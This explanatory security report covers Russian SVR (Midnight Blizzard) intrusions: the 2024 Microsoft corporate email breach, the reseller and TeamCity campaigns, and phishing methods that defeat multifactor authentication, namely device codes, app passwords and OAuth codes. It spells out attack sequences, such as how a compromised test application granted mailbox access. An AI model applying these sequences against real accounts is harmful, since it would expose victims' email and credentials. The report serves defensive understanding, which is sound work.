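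A test account would normally have given no access to executives' email, because most permissions apply only within one tenant, but applications can work across tenants. An application's owners manage its secrets in its home tenant, and other tenants can admit it too. Each of those tenants has its own service principal for the application, with whatever permissions that tenant's administrators approve. A test application still had high privileges that someone had once granted it in Microsoft's corporate tenant. Anyone who controlled the application in its poorly protected home tenant could therefore use those privileges in the well-protected corporate one.

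Microsoft wrote only that the group had managed to "compromise" this application. *Microsoft Breach* (Robbins, 2024) interprets the word to mean that the intruders had added their own credential to it. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it is probably correct, because the group had done the same to other companies' applications in the SolarWinds campaign.

With the test application under their control, the intruders:

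1. created more applications of their own
2. created a new user account and used it to approve those applications in the corporate tenant
3. used the old test application to give the new ones permission to open mailboxes
4. signed in as the new applications and collected email.

As in the SolarWinds campaign, the applications could sign in without an MFA prompt, and the intruders could have used them to keep accessing the mailboxes even if someone had closed the test account.

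| What the intruders did | What would have stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|
| Guessed a password | MFA on the test account |
| Took over the test application | Deleting it, or removing its privileges in the corporate tenant |
| Approved new applications | A prompt check of every new approval |
| Gave them access to mailboxes | An alert whenever an application receives this permission |

Removing the test application's privileges would probably have been the most valuable of these measures, because the guessed password would then have given access only to a test tenant. Microsoft recommends the alert to its customers, but either it had no such alert itself or nobody acted on it in time. Microsoft also advises customers to restrict each application to the mailboxes it needs, but that would not have been enough here, because the intruders controlled an application that could grant wider access.

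The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, classifies the missing MFA as an example of inadequate cloud security strategy. That seems fair, since any large company will occasionally forget an account and needs a routine way to find forgotten ones.

### Traffic from ordinary homes

The intruders used residential proxy networks to make their traffic look like it came from home internet connections, both in the test tenant and when reading corporate email. The allied advisory of February 2024 also described this practice.

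Defenders often share lists of IP addresses that hackers have used, so that others can block them or search for them in old records. Such lists were of little use here. The group changed addresses so often that any list would soon have been out of date, and blocking the addresses would have shut out legitimate users who shared them. Spreading the password guesses over many households would also have hidden that a single group was making them.

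Using a proxy network can also expose an intruder. A real employee tends to sign in from a few familiar places, while an account used through a proxy network may appear in one household after another, which Microsoft notes makes its software more likely to raise an alert. An application connecting from a private home should look even stranger, because company applications normally run on servers. But a test account that hardly anyone used may have had too little normal activity for comparison. Microsoft's investigators eventually found the intrusion in records of how programs had been reading mailboxes.

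### Whose email did they take?

Microsoft said the intruders had entered "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts but would not give a number. The accounts belonged to members of the senior leadership team and employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. The intruders took some emails and attached documents.

According to Microsoft's investigation, the hackers first looked for information about their own group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's researchers follow the group closely and warn its victims. By reading the researchers' emails, the group might learn which of its operations they had noticed and which it could safely continue. It had shown a similar interest in American counter-intelligence investigations during the SolarWinds campaign.

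Microsoft shut the intruders out of the mailboxes on or about 13 January, the day after it discovered them, according to its SEC filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). By then the intruders had copied emails, some of which contained secrets that still worked.

### The second phase

On 8 March Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group was using information from the stolen email to get, or try to get, further access. The group had already reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) describes the secrets the group found as passwords, certificates and authentication keys.

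Microsoft and its customers had shared some of these secrets by email. For example, a customer asking for technical help might send an engineer a key. The key stays in the engineer's mailbox after the fault is fixed, so a thief who copies the mailbox gets it without accessing the customer's own systems. The customer must learn that the key was in the stolen email before they know to replace it. Microsoft was searching the same messages as the intruders and warning customers as it found their secrets.

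Microsoft reported that the group had also increased some of its activity, such as password spraying, by as much as tenfold in February from an already high level in January. The group continued its attacks despite public exposure, as it had in the years of the Dukes.

Microsoft has published less about the source code than it did after the SolarWinds campaign, when it named the products whose code the intruders had downloaded. Bajak reported that a Microsoft spokesman would not describe the code or say what the intruders could do with it. Tom Kellermann of the security firm Contrast Security warned that Russia could now mount supply-chain attacks on Microsoft's customers. The stolen code and secrets might help with such attacks, but Microsoft had not reported that the intruders had altered any of its code.

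### CISA's emergency directive

The stolen email included correspondence with American government agencies. On 2 April 2024 CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, ordering the affected agencies to deal with the theft. Federal civilian agencies have to obey these directives. *ED 24-02*, which CISA made public on 11 April, called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk".

Agencies that knew or suspected that the intruders had one of their passwords, tokens or keys had to act on it immediately. By 30 April they also had to:

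- reset credentials in the applications connected with it
- deactivate any of those applications they no longer needed
- check the sign-in records of the exposed accounts for signs of misuse.

Every affected agency had until the same date to find out what its stolen emails contained and assess the possible harm, whether or not it knew of an exposed secret.

Microsoft agreed to give agencies metadata, or identifying details, for the stolen emails that contained secrets, and to provide metadata for all the stolen federal correspondence if a joint investigative task force asked for it. It did not commit to providing the messages themselves. CISA told agencies how to get the full text, but they still had to do a good deal of work to find out what Russian intelligence already knew about them.

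The directive did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, so it does not show whether the intruders took their correspondence. CISA did not publicly name the affected civilian agencies. CISA (2024) said in its public alert that organisations outside the federal government might also have lost email.

Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024), in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*, reported that three agencies confirmed they were affected. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most detailed account. Around January, the intruders used a set of credentials from the stolen email to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account for one second. Officials thought the intruders were checking whether the credentials worked, presumably to prepare for a larger break-in. The department changed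 its credentials after Microsoft notified it in March. The intruders may therefore have had working credentials for weeks, though the department had found no sign that they took anything more.

The US Agency for Global Media, which provides news in countries where the press is restricted, learned that some of its data might have been stolen. A spokesperson said the intruders did not get any security information or sensitive personal data. The Peace Corps said only that its technical staff had "been able to mitigate the vulnerability" after hearing from Microsoft.

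Microsoft was still notifying other customers at the end of June, more than five months after the discovery. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024) reported that Microsoft was telling these customers which of their messages the group had taken. They included more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas, according to Insurance Journal (2024). An unnamed source said the state's transport department and securities regulator were among them.

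### Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Five days after Microsoft's first announcement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American company that sells servers and cloud services, disclosed that the same group had been in its email. CRN's *HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack* confirmed that the email system was Microsoft Office 365. The intruders had been taking data since May 2023 from a small percentage of HPE's mailboxes, including some belonging to cybersecurity and sales staff. The thefts began about six months before the group guessed the password at Microsoft, so the intruders could not have used the email stolen from Microsoft to get into HPE.

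HPE had already learned in June 2023 that the group had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, as early as May. The company brought in outside experts, took measures intended to end the intrusion, and concluded that the theft had not materially harmed it. On 12 December it learned of the mailbox theft. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the filing in which HPE judged the two thefts "likely related". If they were, the June investigation had missed the more serious part of the intrusion.

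HPE would not tell reporters who had warned it in December. Microsoft is an obvious candidate, since it had said in August 2023 that it was notifying customers whom Midnight Blizzard had attacked. If Microsoft did send the warning, it found the group in a customer's email exactly a month before it found the group in its own email.

HPE took more than a year to establish whose personal details were in the mailboxes. It began notifying those people on 29 January 2025, according to *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company* (Thomson, 2025), a letter from HPE's lawyers to Maryland's attorney general. The lawyers stated that HPE had contained the intrusion, repaired the damage, replaced passwords, tokens and keys, and tightened the rules for administrators' sign-ins.

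### Did the intruders reach customers' systems or AI systems?

Public statements on this question changed as the investigation went on.

| Date in 2024 | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Microsoft | No evidence of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems |
| 8 March | Microsoft | Intruders had reached some source code and internal systems; no evidence that customer-facing systems hosted by Microsoft were compromised |
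| 11 April | CISA | Not aware of any agency production environment compromised through exposed credentials |
| July | Veterans Affairs | Intruders had entered a test environment for one second |

Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, made the April statement in a press briefing, according to TechTarget's *CISA*. His statement is consistent with what happened at Veterans Affairs because the intruders entered a test environment there. Microsoft's March statement is also consistent with it if "customer-facing systems" means the services Microsoft runs and not what each customer keeps in its own tenant. But a customer who read either statement quickly could have wrongly concluded that the intruders had not used the stolen credentials to enter any customer's cloud.

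Microsoft's January statement that it had no evidence of access to source code was out of date seven weeks later. The March post contains no assurance about AI systems. That omission does not show that the intruders got into them, but Microsoft had not said which internal systems they reached, so outsiders could not tell whether any involved AI. "No evidence" is also a limited claim during an investigation, because it depends on what the company has checked so far and how good its records are.

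Redmond objected to another part of the January statement because the executives' mailboxes were in Microsoft's own Microsoft 365 tenant, so the intruders had been inside a system in daily use. He acknowledged that Microsoft might have meant only the systems that deliver its cloud services to customers, but if so, it could easily have made that clear.

In SentinelOne's *Microsoft's Dangerous Addiction To Security Revenue*, Alex Stamos, an executive at the security company, called the word "legacy" a dodge. He is right, because an application in the test tenant had working access to the corporate one, however old the test tenant was. Microsoft's description of the tenant as "non-production" has the same problem. Stamos also argued that Microsoft's identity system is so complicated that administrators can't easily see which accounts and applications have power over which others. Microsoft maintained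 that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. That may well be true in a narrow sense, since the application worked as somebody had set it up. But if Microsoft's own staff could lose track of such a powerful permission, ordinary customers are likely to as well.

Stamos inferred that other companies had been breached in the same way. Microsoft had written only that the group was "targeting" them, but Stamos could cite a *Washington Post* reporter whose sources put the number of breached companies at ten or more. He also accused Microsoft of treating its own failure as a chance to sell security products, several of which it recommended in the technical post, and compared this to charging extra for seat belts. He acknowledged that SentinelOne sells competing products.

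Several of the other critics worked for security companies. TechTarget's *Security executives slam Microsoft over latest breach* quotes Amit Yoran, chief executive of Tenable, as saying that MFA can prevent this kind of breach and that Microsoft should meet a higher standard because it is so important to everyone else's security. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that without such basic measures "you don't stand a chance against teenagers, let alone the SVR". An executive at Mimecast, which had lost a certificate to the group, blamed Microsoft for neglecting low-priority accounts. These critics had a commercial interest in the argument, but Microsoft had conceded that MFA was missing.

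Microsoft replied that it had disclosed the attack within days and then published guidance for others, and that no organisation is immune to such persistent attackers. The speed of its first disclosure deserves some credit. Yoran was unpersuaded, and after the March update he accused the company of "misleading statements" that hid the whole truth. The public record supports the milder criticism that Microsoft gave broad reassurances before it knew how far the intruders had got.

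In December 2023, Microsoft had also warned the public about hackers who guess passwords and then misuse applications. The Record's *Microsoft says Russian hackers used previously identified tactic* points out that the warning at times used the same words as Microsoft's later account of its own breach. The warning came too late to keep the intruders out of the test tenant, but Microsoft might have found them sooner if it had searched its own tenants for the problem it was describing.

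### Has Microsoft removed them?

In March 2024 Microsoft was still trying to evict the group, Bajak reported. In an amended filing that month, the company described the group's attempts to use the stolen information as ongoing and warned that "further unauthorized access may occur".

Microsoft has since changed how it describes the breach in its annual reports. In July 2024 it wrote that the intruders "used and may continue to use" what they had taken to get into source code and internal systems, and that it might discover further effects of the breach. In the 2025 report, *Risk Factors* describes that access as entirely in the past. It drops the sentence about further effects but warns that the intruders "could continue to utilize" the information in new attempts to gain access. Microsoft kept that description in its report for the year to June 2026.

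CISA retired the emergency directive in January 2026 along with nine others, according to TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reported that CISA had reviewed the directives and found that they had met their objectives. Those objectives concerned federal agencies' own accounts and correspondence, so the closure is not a finding about Microsoft's network.

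The move to the past tense suggests that Microsoft no longer sees the group inside its systems, but none of the three annual reports states that the company has fully removed the intruders. Companies write these passages to warn investors about risks, so they are weaker evidence than an investigator's report.

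## Did the SVR keep using suppliers after SolarWinds?

The SVR's hackers kept breaking into technology suppliers after the SolarWinds campaign was discovered in December 2020, but they used simpler methods. In 2021 they targeted companies that resell and manage cloud services, and in 2023 they broke into servers that software developers use to build their products. Either campaign could have given them access to the suppliers' customers. There is no public evidence that they tampered with another software maker's updates, as they had with SolarWinds' Orion.

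### How a reseller gets into its customers' tenants

Many organisations buy Microsoft's cloud services through a reseller, which may also set up and manage the services. In 2021 resellers commonly did this work through delegated administrative privileges (DAP). The customer gave the reseller administrator rights over its tenant, and the reseller's staff signed in with their own work accounts to manage it. This was convenient because, as Microsoft explains, the reseller didn't need separate accounts in each customer's tenant and could apply its own security policies to its staff.

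But a reseller with poor security could expose even customers whose own security was good. An intruder who took over the right account at the reseller could enter multiple customers' tenants without knowing any of their passwords.

Microsoft found that resellers and customers often didn't check how people used the resellers' administrative rights or remove those rights when the job was over. For example, the staff of a reseller hired to move a company's email to the cloud in 2017 might still have been able to administer the company's tenant in 2021.

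It was also hard to give a reseller only the rights it needed. An organisation could choose among dozens of roles for its own administrators, but CrowdStrike found that resellers had only two substantial options. A "helpdesk agent" could do little more than reset passwords, while an "admin agent" had access close to that of a global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. A reseller that needed something in between had to be an admin agent.

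### The reseller campaign of 2021

The first public signs came in December 2020, when Microsoft warned CrowdStrike that someone had tried to hack it through a reseller that handled its Microsoft Office licences. The attempt failed, but *The Washington Post* reported that Russian government hackers had used a reseller to steal email from at least one other company, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft Warns CrowdStrike of Hackers Targeting Azure Cloud Customers* (2020). CrowdStrike then released a free tool for finding excessive permissions in Microsoft cloud tenants. The tool could not show what rights resellers held, because Microsoft had not documented how to retrieve that information. CRN's *CrowdStrike Fends Off Attack Attempted By SolarWinds Hackers* reported that customers would have to check for themselves.

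The following October, Microsoft (2021) announced that Midnight Blizzard had been attacking resellers and other technology service providers since May. It had notified more than 140 of them and believed that the group had broken into as many as 14. The intruders used password spraying and phishing to get genuine credentials, rather than exploiting software flaws. They hoped to use the resellers' access to their customers.

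Microsoft also gave figures for all the group's attacks, not only those on resellers. Between 1 July and 19 October, it told 609 customers that the group had attacked them a total of 22,868 times, with a success rate in the low single digits. In the previous three years, it had notified customers 20,500 times of attacks by hackers working for any government. The two totals may not count quite the same thing, and password spraying produces many failed attempts, so they are better evidence of how active the group was than of how much harm it did.

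Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had reached through the 14 resellers, or what it had taken from them. CrowdStrike described one case in which the intruders used accounts at a Microsoft partner to enter several customers' Office 365 tenants. The partner's staff had good reason to sign in to other companies' tenants, so these sign-ins were not suspicious on their own. CrowdStrike identified the intruders by comparing the sign-ins with known traces of the group's other operations.

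A reseller could also be one of several companies the group passed through to reach its target. In an example that Microsoft published, the group went through four providers. The victim of such an intrusion may never have heard of the company where it began. In another incident, the intruders used the kind of access resellers have to run commands on virtual machines in the cloud, and from there got into computers on the victim's premises.

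Since September 2020, months before the campaign began, Microsoft had required resellers to use MFA when administering customers' tenants. Microsoft did not explain how the intruders got into the 14 resellers despite the rule. Some may not have been following it, since Microsoft told resellers in October 2021 to check that they complied.

### What did Microsoft change?

Microsoft replaced the old rights with granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP). A reseller now asks for particular roles in one customer's tenant for a limited time, and the customer must agree. Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* explains that a reseller's staff no longer have access to every customer by default, and that staff who manage Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, do not automatically become global administrators.

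CRN's *Deadlines Loom For Microsoft Security Partners' Granular Delegated Administrator Privileges Transition* reported that Microsoft planned to stop creating the old administrator privileges for new customers on 17 January 2023, and to start removing any that had gone unused for 90 days. But Microsoft did not finish switching new customers to GDAP until 2 December 2023, more than two years after it disclosed the campaign against resellers. It had begun moving existing customers in May 2023, according to a Microsoft notice (2023).

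An intruder who takes over a reseller's account today may still have broad powers in its customers' tenants. If a reseller had not made the switch itself, Microsoft created the new relationship for it, with eight default roles and later nine. One role lets its holder assign roles in the tenant, so an intruder could use it to give an account more power. Another lets its holder reset any user's sign-in methods, including an administrator's. Microsoft also suppressed the emails that would normally have told customers about the change, although customers could find the new relationship in their tenant's settings and audit logs.

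Access under GDAP has a maximum initial term of two years, but Microsoft lets resellers set it to renew automatically for six months at a time, without asking the customer again, unless it includes the global administrator role. GDAP has probably done more to remove forgotten access than to limit what an active reseller, or someone impersonating one, can do.

### The break-ins at TeamCity servers in 2023

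In September 2023 the SVR's hackers began breaking into build servers, the kind of machine they had used to insert the SolarWinds backdoor. These servers ran TeamCity, a program made by the Prague company JetBrains that automates compiling, testing and releasing software. CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Exploiting JetBrains TeamCity CVE Globally*, an advisory that American, British and Polish agencies published that December, describes what an intruder could get from one:

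- the developer's source code
- the certificates with which the developer signs its products
- a way to alter the software while the server compiles or delivers it.

The intruders used a flaw, CVE-2023-42793, that let an attacker bypass TeamCity's sign-in and run their own code on the server, usually with high privileges. Hackread's *Russian APT29 Hacked US Biomedical Giant in TeamCity-Linked Breach* reports that researchers at the security company Sonar discovered the flaw on 6 September and that it was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. JetBrains released a fix in mid-September.

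On 27 September the security company Rapid7 published working code for exploiting the flaw, according to FortiGuard Labs' *JetBrains TeamCity Authentication Bypass Attack*. The SVR's campaign began at about the same time. Organisations that installed the fix promptly or kept their TeamCity servers off the public internet would have been safe from it. North Korean groups were exploiting the same flaw by October, so a break-in through TeamCity that autumn was not necessarily the SVR's work.

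Exposed servers far outnumbered known victims. In December, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, counted nearly 800 TeamCity servers worldwide that still lacked the fix, according to Vumetric's *Russian hackers target unpatched JetBrains TeamCity servers* (2023). Lincoln Daily News' *US officials say Russians hackers are launching potential SolarWinds-style operations* reported that JetBrains put the share still unpatched at less than 2 per cent. More servers would have been exposed in September, when the break-ins began.

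CISA and its partners identified a few dozen compromised companies in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, with more than a hundred compromised devices in total. They did not think they had found every victim. Those they found included an energy trade association, hosting companies, and makers of software for billing, medical devices, employee monitoring and video games. The agencies saw no pattern except that each victim had an unpatched server exposed to the internet, and concluded that the SVR had compromised whichever companies it could.

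### What did the intruders do with the build servers?

The SVR's hackers mostly used the TeamCity servers to get into the rest of the victims' networks. After taking over a server, they studied the machine, collected stored passwords, moved to other computers and installed backdoors so they could return. CISA reports that in a few cases they also took cookies and saved logins from browsers. On some machines they disabled the security software.

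The intruders communicated with their main backdoor, GraphicalProton, through OneDrive and Dropbox, hiding the messages in image files. The Dukes had used OneDrive in much the same way in 2015. In several cases, the intruders hid the backdoor on victims' systems in altered copies of ordinary programs, including an antivirus product. The agencies did not report that the intruders had broken into the companies that make those programs.

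The agencies had not seen the intruders use any of this access to tamper with software as in the SolarWinds attack. *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Actors Use JetBrains TeamCity CVE* (2023), published by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, says they were "unaware of any attempts". CISA's version adds that the small number of victims and their apparently random selection were a sign that it had not happened. The agencies also believed that the SVR had not yet used its access to reach the developers' customers and was probably still in a "preparatory phase".

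The random selection of victims is only moderate evidence. The intruders could have picked out the interesting ones later, as they did with SUNBURST, and an altered build is hard to notice. But the agencies exposed the TeamCity campaign in less than three months, which left the intruders little time. They had spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before they shipped a backdoor.

Defenders may also have stopped the operation before it went further. CERT Polska says that Polish, American and British services, working with private companies, identified the victims and disabled the intruders' infrastructure. Microsoft closed all the known accounts the intruders had used to control their malware. The Polish agencies, which took part in the disruption, described it as stopping an attempt to get into the software supply chains of dozens of organisations. That description assumes the SVR wanted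 to reach the victims' customers. CISA mentions a more modest possible use of the access, which was to route the group's communications through the victims' networks, where they would be hard to detect.

### How do the two campaigns compare with SolarWinds?

| | SolarWinds | Cloud resellers | TeamCity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way into the supplier | Still uncertain | Password spraying and phishing | A published flaw in unpatched servers |
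| Preparation | More than a year inside the company, and malware written for its build process | Probably little for any one reseller | Little before the break-in; custom backdoors afterwards |
| Known reach | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the update; fewer than 100 hacked through it | Up to 14 resellers and at least several customers | A few dozen companies, but none of their customers |
| Public warning | About nine months after the first tainted update | About five months after the attacks began | Less than three months after the attacks began |

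The reseller campaign probably offered the better return on effort. One guessed password at the right reseller could give the intruders near-total control of several tenants, including the email that the SVR usually wants. They didn't need to write malware or understand how anyone's software was built. But the campaign was easier to detect, because failed sign-ins leave records, and many of these were in systems that Microsoft could see. Microsoft believed it had discovered the campaign early.

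Through TeamCity, the intruders got into machines from which they might have repeated the SolarWinds operation, but they hadn't chosen the companies, and some, such as a video game maker, were of little obvious use to a foreign intelligence service. To get more from the access, they would have had to find a developer with interesting customers, learn how it built its product, and write a tool that could change the product without breaking it. CERT Polska notes that this kind of operation takes significant resources, access and research. The campaign was also easier to find because the flaw was widely discussed and defenders were already looking for break-ins through TeamCity.

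The SVR lost less when its simpler campaigns failed. If one reseller changed its passwords, the group could try another the same day, whereas the discovery of SUNBURST exposed an operation that had taken well over a year to prepare. That may be why the group turned to simpler methods, but the public record is also biased towards them because defenders find noisy campaigns more easily. Operation Ghost, the group's espionage campaign against European foreign ministries, went unreported for about six years. A careful compromise of another software maker could have gone unnoticed for about as long.

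### TeamViewer and later cases

In June 2024 the group broke into TeamViewer, a German company whose software lets people control a computer remotely. Support staff use it to repair colleagues' and customers' machines, so an intruder who could tamper with it might reach many computers. The security company NCC Group advised organisations to remove the software until more was known about the attack, or at least to closely monitor computers that had it.

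On 26 June 2024, TeamViewer noticed suspicious activity in an ordinary employee's account and, with help from outside investigators, attributed it to Midnight Blizzard. The intruders had used the account to copy the staff directory, which contained names, work contact details and encrypted passwords for the company's internal systems. TeamViewer found that they had not touched its product, its customers' data or the platform that connects customers' computers (TeamViewer 2024).

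TeamViewer credited its separation of office systems from its product, with different servers, networks and accounts for each. That explanation is plausible. At Microsoft, by contrast, the intruders got from a test tenant into the corporate one. TeamViewer closed the main part of its investigation after only eight days. Microsoft's experts took part, but the only public account of the results is TeamViewer's own. By that account, the intruders didn't reach any customers through TeamViewer, so this was a break-in at a supplier but not a supply-chain compromise. The group's aim is unknown.

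The theft of Microsoft's email came closer to one, because it gave the group credentials that worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

There seems to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of the SVR tampering with a software maker's product. Of the cases from those years, the 2026 hotel Wi-Fi campaign best fits the definition of a supply-chain compromise. Intruders whom Microsoft links to Midnight Blizzard compromised Wi-Fi vendors to reach hotel guests.

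## How are people tricked into handing over cloud access despite multifactor authentication?

Midnight Blizzard often gets past multifactor authentication by persuading an account's owner to supply the second proof of identity, or to create a credential that doesn't need one. The group, and other hackers whom security companies have linked to it with varying confidence, have used five main deceptions since 2021.

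| Deception | What the victim sees | What the intruder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts | One sign-in request after another on their phone | A signed-in session, once the victim approves a request |
| Fake support staff | A chat message with a number to type into an app | A signed-in session |
| Device code phishing | A genuine sign-in page that asks for a code | Tokens for the account |
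| App-password phishing | Instructions for joining a "secure" platform | A password that works without MFA |
| OAuth code phishing | A genuine sign-in, then a request to send back a code or web address | A code that can be exchanged for tokens |

### Repeated prompts and fake support staff

MFA fatigue, in which an intruder sends the victim repeated approval prompts, works only if the intruder already has the victim's password, because each prompt requires a sign-in attempt. Mandiant investigated several such cases in 2021, according to The Record's *Russian hackers bypass 2FA by annoying victims with repeated push notifications*. It is unclear whether the victims tapped "approve" by accident, thought the prompts were a fault, or wanted them to stop. The prompts may also have looked plausible, because they can show the internet address of whoever is signing in, and the group often used addresses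 in the victim's own area.

Mistakenly approving one login prompt could give the group lasting access, because the hackers could then register their own device. The NCSC noted that this worked where the organisation had no rules for checking new devices.

A better kind of prompt makes the user type in a number shown on the sign-in screen. Someone who didn't start the sign-in can't see the number, so they can't approve the sign-in by accident. From late May 2023, Midnight Blizzard got around this by sending people the number.

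The hackers either already had the victim's password or chose an account that used the phone app instead of a password. They started a sign-in, which displayed a number on their screen, and contacted the victim on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, posing as technical support or a security team. If the victim typed the number into the app, the hackers were signed in as the victim. In some cases they then tried to add their own device to the organisation. Microsoft thought this was probably to get round rules that admit only company-managed devices.

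The group sent the messages from real Microsoft tenants belonging to small businesses, which it had broken into and renamed to sound like support services. Teams labels such messages as "External", but an employee may not find that odd if their company uses outside contractors for technical support. Microsoft found that the campaign had affected fewer than 40 organisations worldwide, including governments, non-governmental organisations, and technology, manufacturing and media companies. It did not say how many of them the hackers had got into.

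### Why does device code phishing get past MFA?

Televisions, printers and some other devices have no convenient way for a user to type a password. Device code sign-in lets the user do the typing somewhere else:

1. The device asks the identity provider for a short code and displays it.
2. The user opens the identity provider's sign-in page on a phone or laptop and enters the code.
3. The user signs in there as usual, including MFA.
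4. The identity provider sends tokens to the device.

Schneier on Security's *Device Code Phishing* (2025) describes device code sign-in as two separate paths, one from the device requesting access and one from the browser where the user signs in. Only the code connects them, and the identity provider ordinarily cannot tell whether the two machines are in the same room.

In device code phishing, the intruder's computer takes the place of the television. The intruder requests a code and sends it to the victim, claiming, for example, that it is the ID for an online meeting. The victim completes the second and third steps, and the identity provider then sends the tokens to the intruder.

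People who have learned to spot phishing usually check the web address, because a fake sign-in page has a different address from the real one. This method sends them to Microsoft's real address, so that check finds nothing wrong. Taiwo and Dubree (2026) point out in *The New Hotness in Phishing* that the MFA prompts are also genuine, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. They add that the method often gets past an organisation's rules on who may sign in and from where, because the sign-in takes place on a legitimate Microsoft page.

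Completing MFA doesn't protect the account's owner because it confirms her identity but not who started the session she is approving. Even a hardware key designed not to work on counterfeit websites would complete the sign-in, because the website is real. The intruder gains access without ever learning the password.

Since 2021, Microsoft has asked users to confirm that they are signing in to the application they expect, which gives the victim one clue. But someone who thinks she is joining a Teams meeting may not find the name of another Microsoft product suspicious.

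### Storm-2372, from August 2024

Microsoft (2025) reported in February 2025 that the cluster it calls Storm-2372 had been using this method since August 2024. Its targets were in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East, and included governments, non-governmental organisations, universities, and companies in technology, defence, telecommunications, health and energy.

The hackers often began on WhatsApp, Signal or Teams, posing as a prominent person in the target's field. Once they had built some trust, they emailed an invitation to an online meeting and presented the device code as the meeting ID. After the victim entered the code, the hackers searched the victim's mailbox for words such as "password", "secret" and "ministry" and copied the messages they found. They also sent more device code requests to the victim's colleagues from the victim's own account, so checking the sender's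 address would not have exposed the deception.

The American security company Volexity came across similar attacks in late January 2025, when hackers got into a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Volexity found the method more effective than most other targeted phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing*. The technique wasn't new, but Volexity's chief executive, Steven Adair, said government hackers appeared to have used it only rarely. That rarity may have helped the attackers, since staff training was unlikely to have covered the technique.

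On 14 February 2025, Microsoft reported that it had seen Storm-2372 change its method within the previous day. The hackers now used the victim's approval to register their own device in the organisation's Entra ID. They could then obtain a primary refresh token, which a registered device uses to sign its user in to many services without asking again. The victim did much the same thing as before, but the hackers got wider access and used the new device to collect email.

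### Amazon and the hacked websites

Storm-2372's approach took time because someone had to win each target's trust. In August 2025 Amazon disrupted a campaign that did not involve talking to targets first. Hackers whom Amazon identified as APT29 had broken into legitimate websites and were redirecting about 10 per cent of visitors to pages they controlled.

Those pages imitated the checks that Cloudflare, an internet security company, uses on many websites to tell people from automated programs. Visitors are used to clicking through these checks. The fake check led to a request to authorise the hackers' device through Microsoft's device code sign-in.

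Amazon isolated the servers the hackers were renting from it, worked with Cloudflare and others to disrupt their web addresses, and passed information to Microsoft. The hackers moved to another cloud company and registered new addresses, which Amazon also worked to disrupt. Amazon described the campaign as opportunistic and thought the group was trying to reach more targets. It did not say how many people had seen the fake pages or approved a device, so it is hard to tell whether the hackers gained access to anyone useful to them.

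### The deception of Keir Giles

In 2025, hackers took control of several accounts belonging to Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military and a senior associate at the policy institute Chatham House. They persuaded him to create new passwords for them to use, rather than to enter a password on a fake page.

Some older mail programs can't handle MFA. To let people keep using them, Google lets account owners create an app password, a random 16-character code that gives access to the account without a second authentication step. Anyone who has the code can read the mail until the owner or Google revokes it.

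Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025), in *Same Sea, New Phish*, reconstruct the case for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. On 22 May 2025 Giles received an email from "Claudie S. Weber", supposedly of the US State Department, inviting him to a consultation. He often received such invitations. The sender used a Gmail address but copied in four addresses at the department's real domain. These were probably invented, but the department's mail server apparently doesn't return messages sent to nonexistent addresses, so Giles could reasonably have assumed that four officials were reading the exchange and would object if something was wrong.

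When he replied that the date might not suit him, "Weber" didn't press him. She suggested that he register for the department's "MS DoS Guest Tenant" so that he could take part in future meetings, and sent a PDF with instructions to create an app password, label it "ms.state.gov" and send it to his contact. The PDF contained no malware for security software to find. The label made the password seem connected to a government system, but Google lets users type anything in that field.

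Giles first followed the instructions with an account that the hackers apparently didn't want. They said their IT team needed to troubleshoot the registration and asked for screenshots from his work and personal accounts. After more than ten exchanges over several weeks, he had sent them app passwords for multiple accounts. He later said the "unhurried pacing" helped make the story believable.

Google notifies an account's owner whenever someone creates an app password (Roncone and Shields, 2025, *What's in an ASP?*). But the notice is of little use to an owner who has just created the password on purpose. Google identified the attack and locked the accounts. Giles then found a record of a suspicious sign-in attempt on 4 June.

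Giles suspected that the hackers would alter his messages and leak them, and Scott-Railton and colleagues thought this likely. If the SVR was responsible, a leak would be somewhat unusual for the agency, since Midnight Blizzard seems not to have published what it read at the Democratic National Committee.

Giles was one of several targets. Google, which calls the hackers UNC6293, found that they had been approaching prominent academics and critics of Russia since at least April 2025. Google published its findings on 18 June, and later that month the hackers returned with new email accounts and new labels for the app passwords, trying to resume contact with people who had answered them before. In a separate campaign, they tried to get people to approve a device through Microsoft's device code sign-in.

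### Requests to share an OAuth code

When a user approves an application's request for access, the identity provider often sends the browser to a web address that contains a code. The application exchanges this code for tokens. This normally takes a moment, and the user never needs to look at the code.

In OAuth code phishing, the victim signs in on a genuine page and passes MFA. The hackers then ask the victim to copy the resulting code, or the whole web address containing it, and send it to them, pretending this is the last step in joining a call or opening a document. Few people would recognise that a long web address can be as sensitive as a password.

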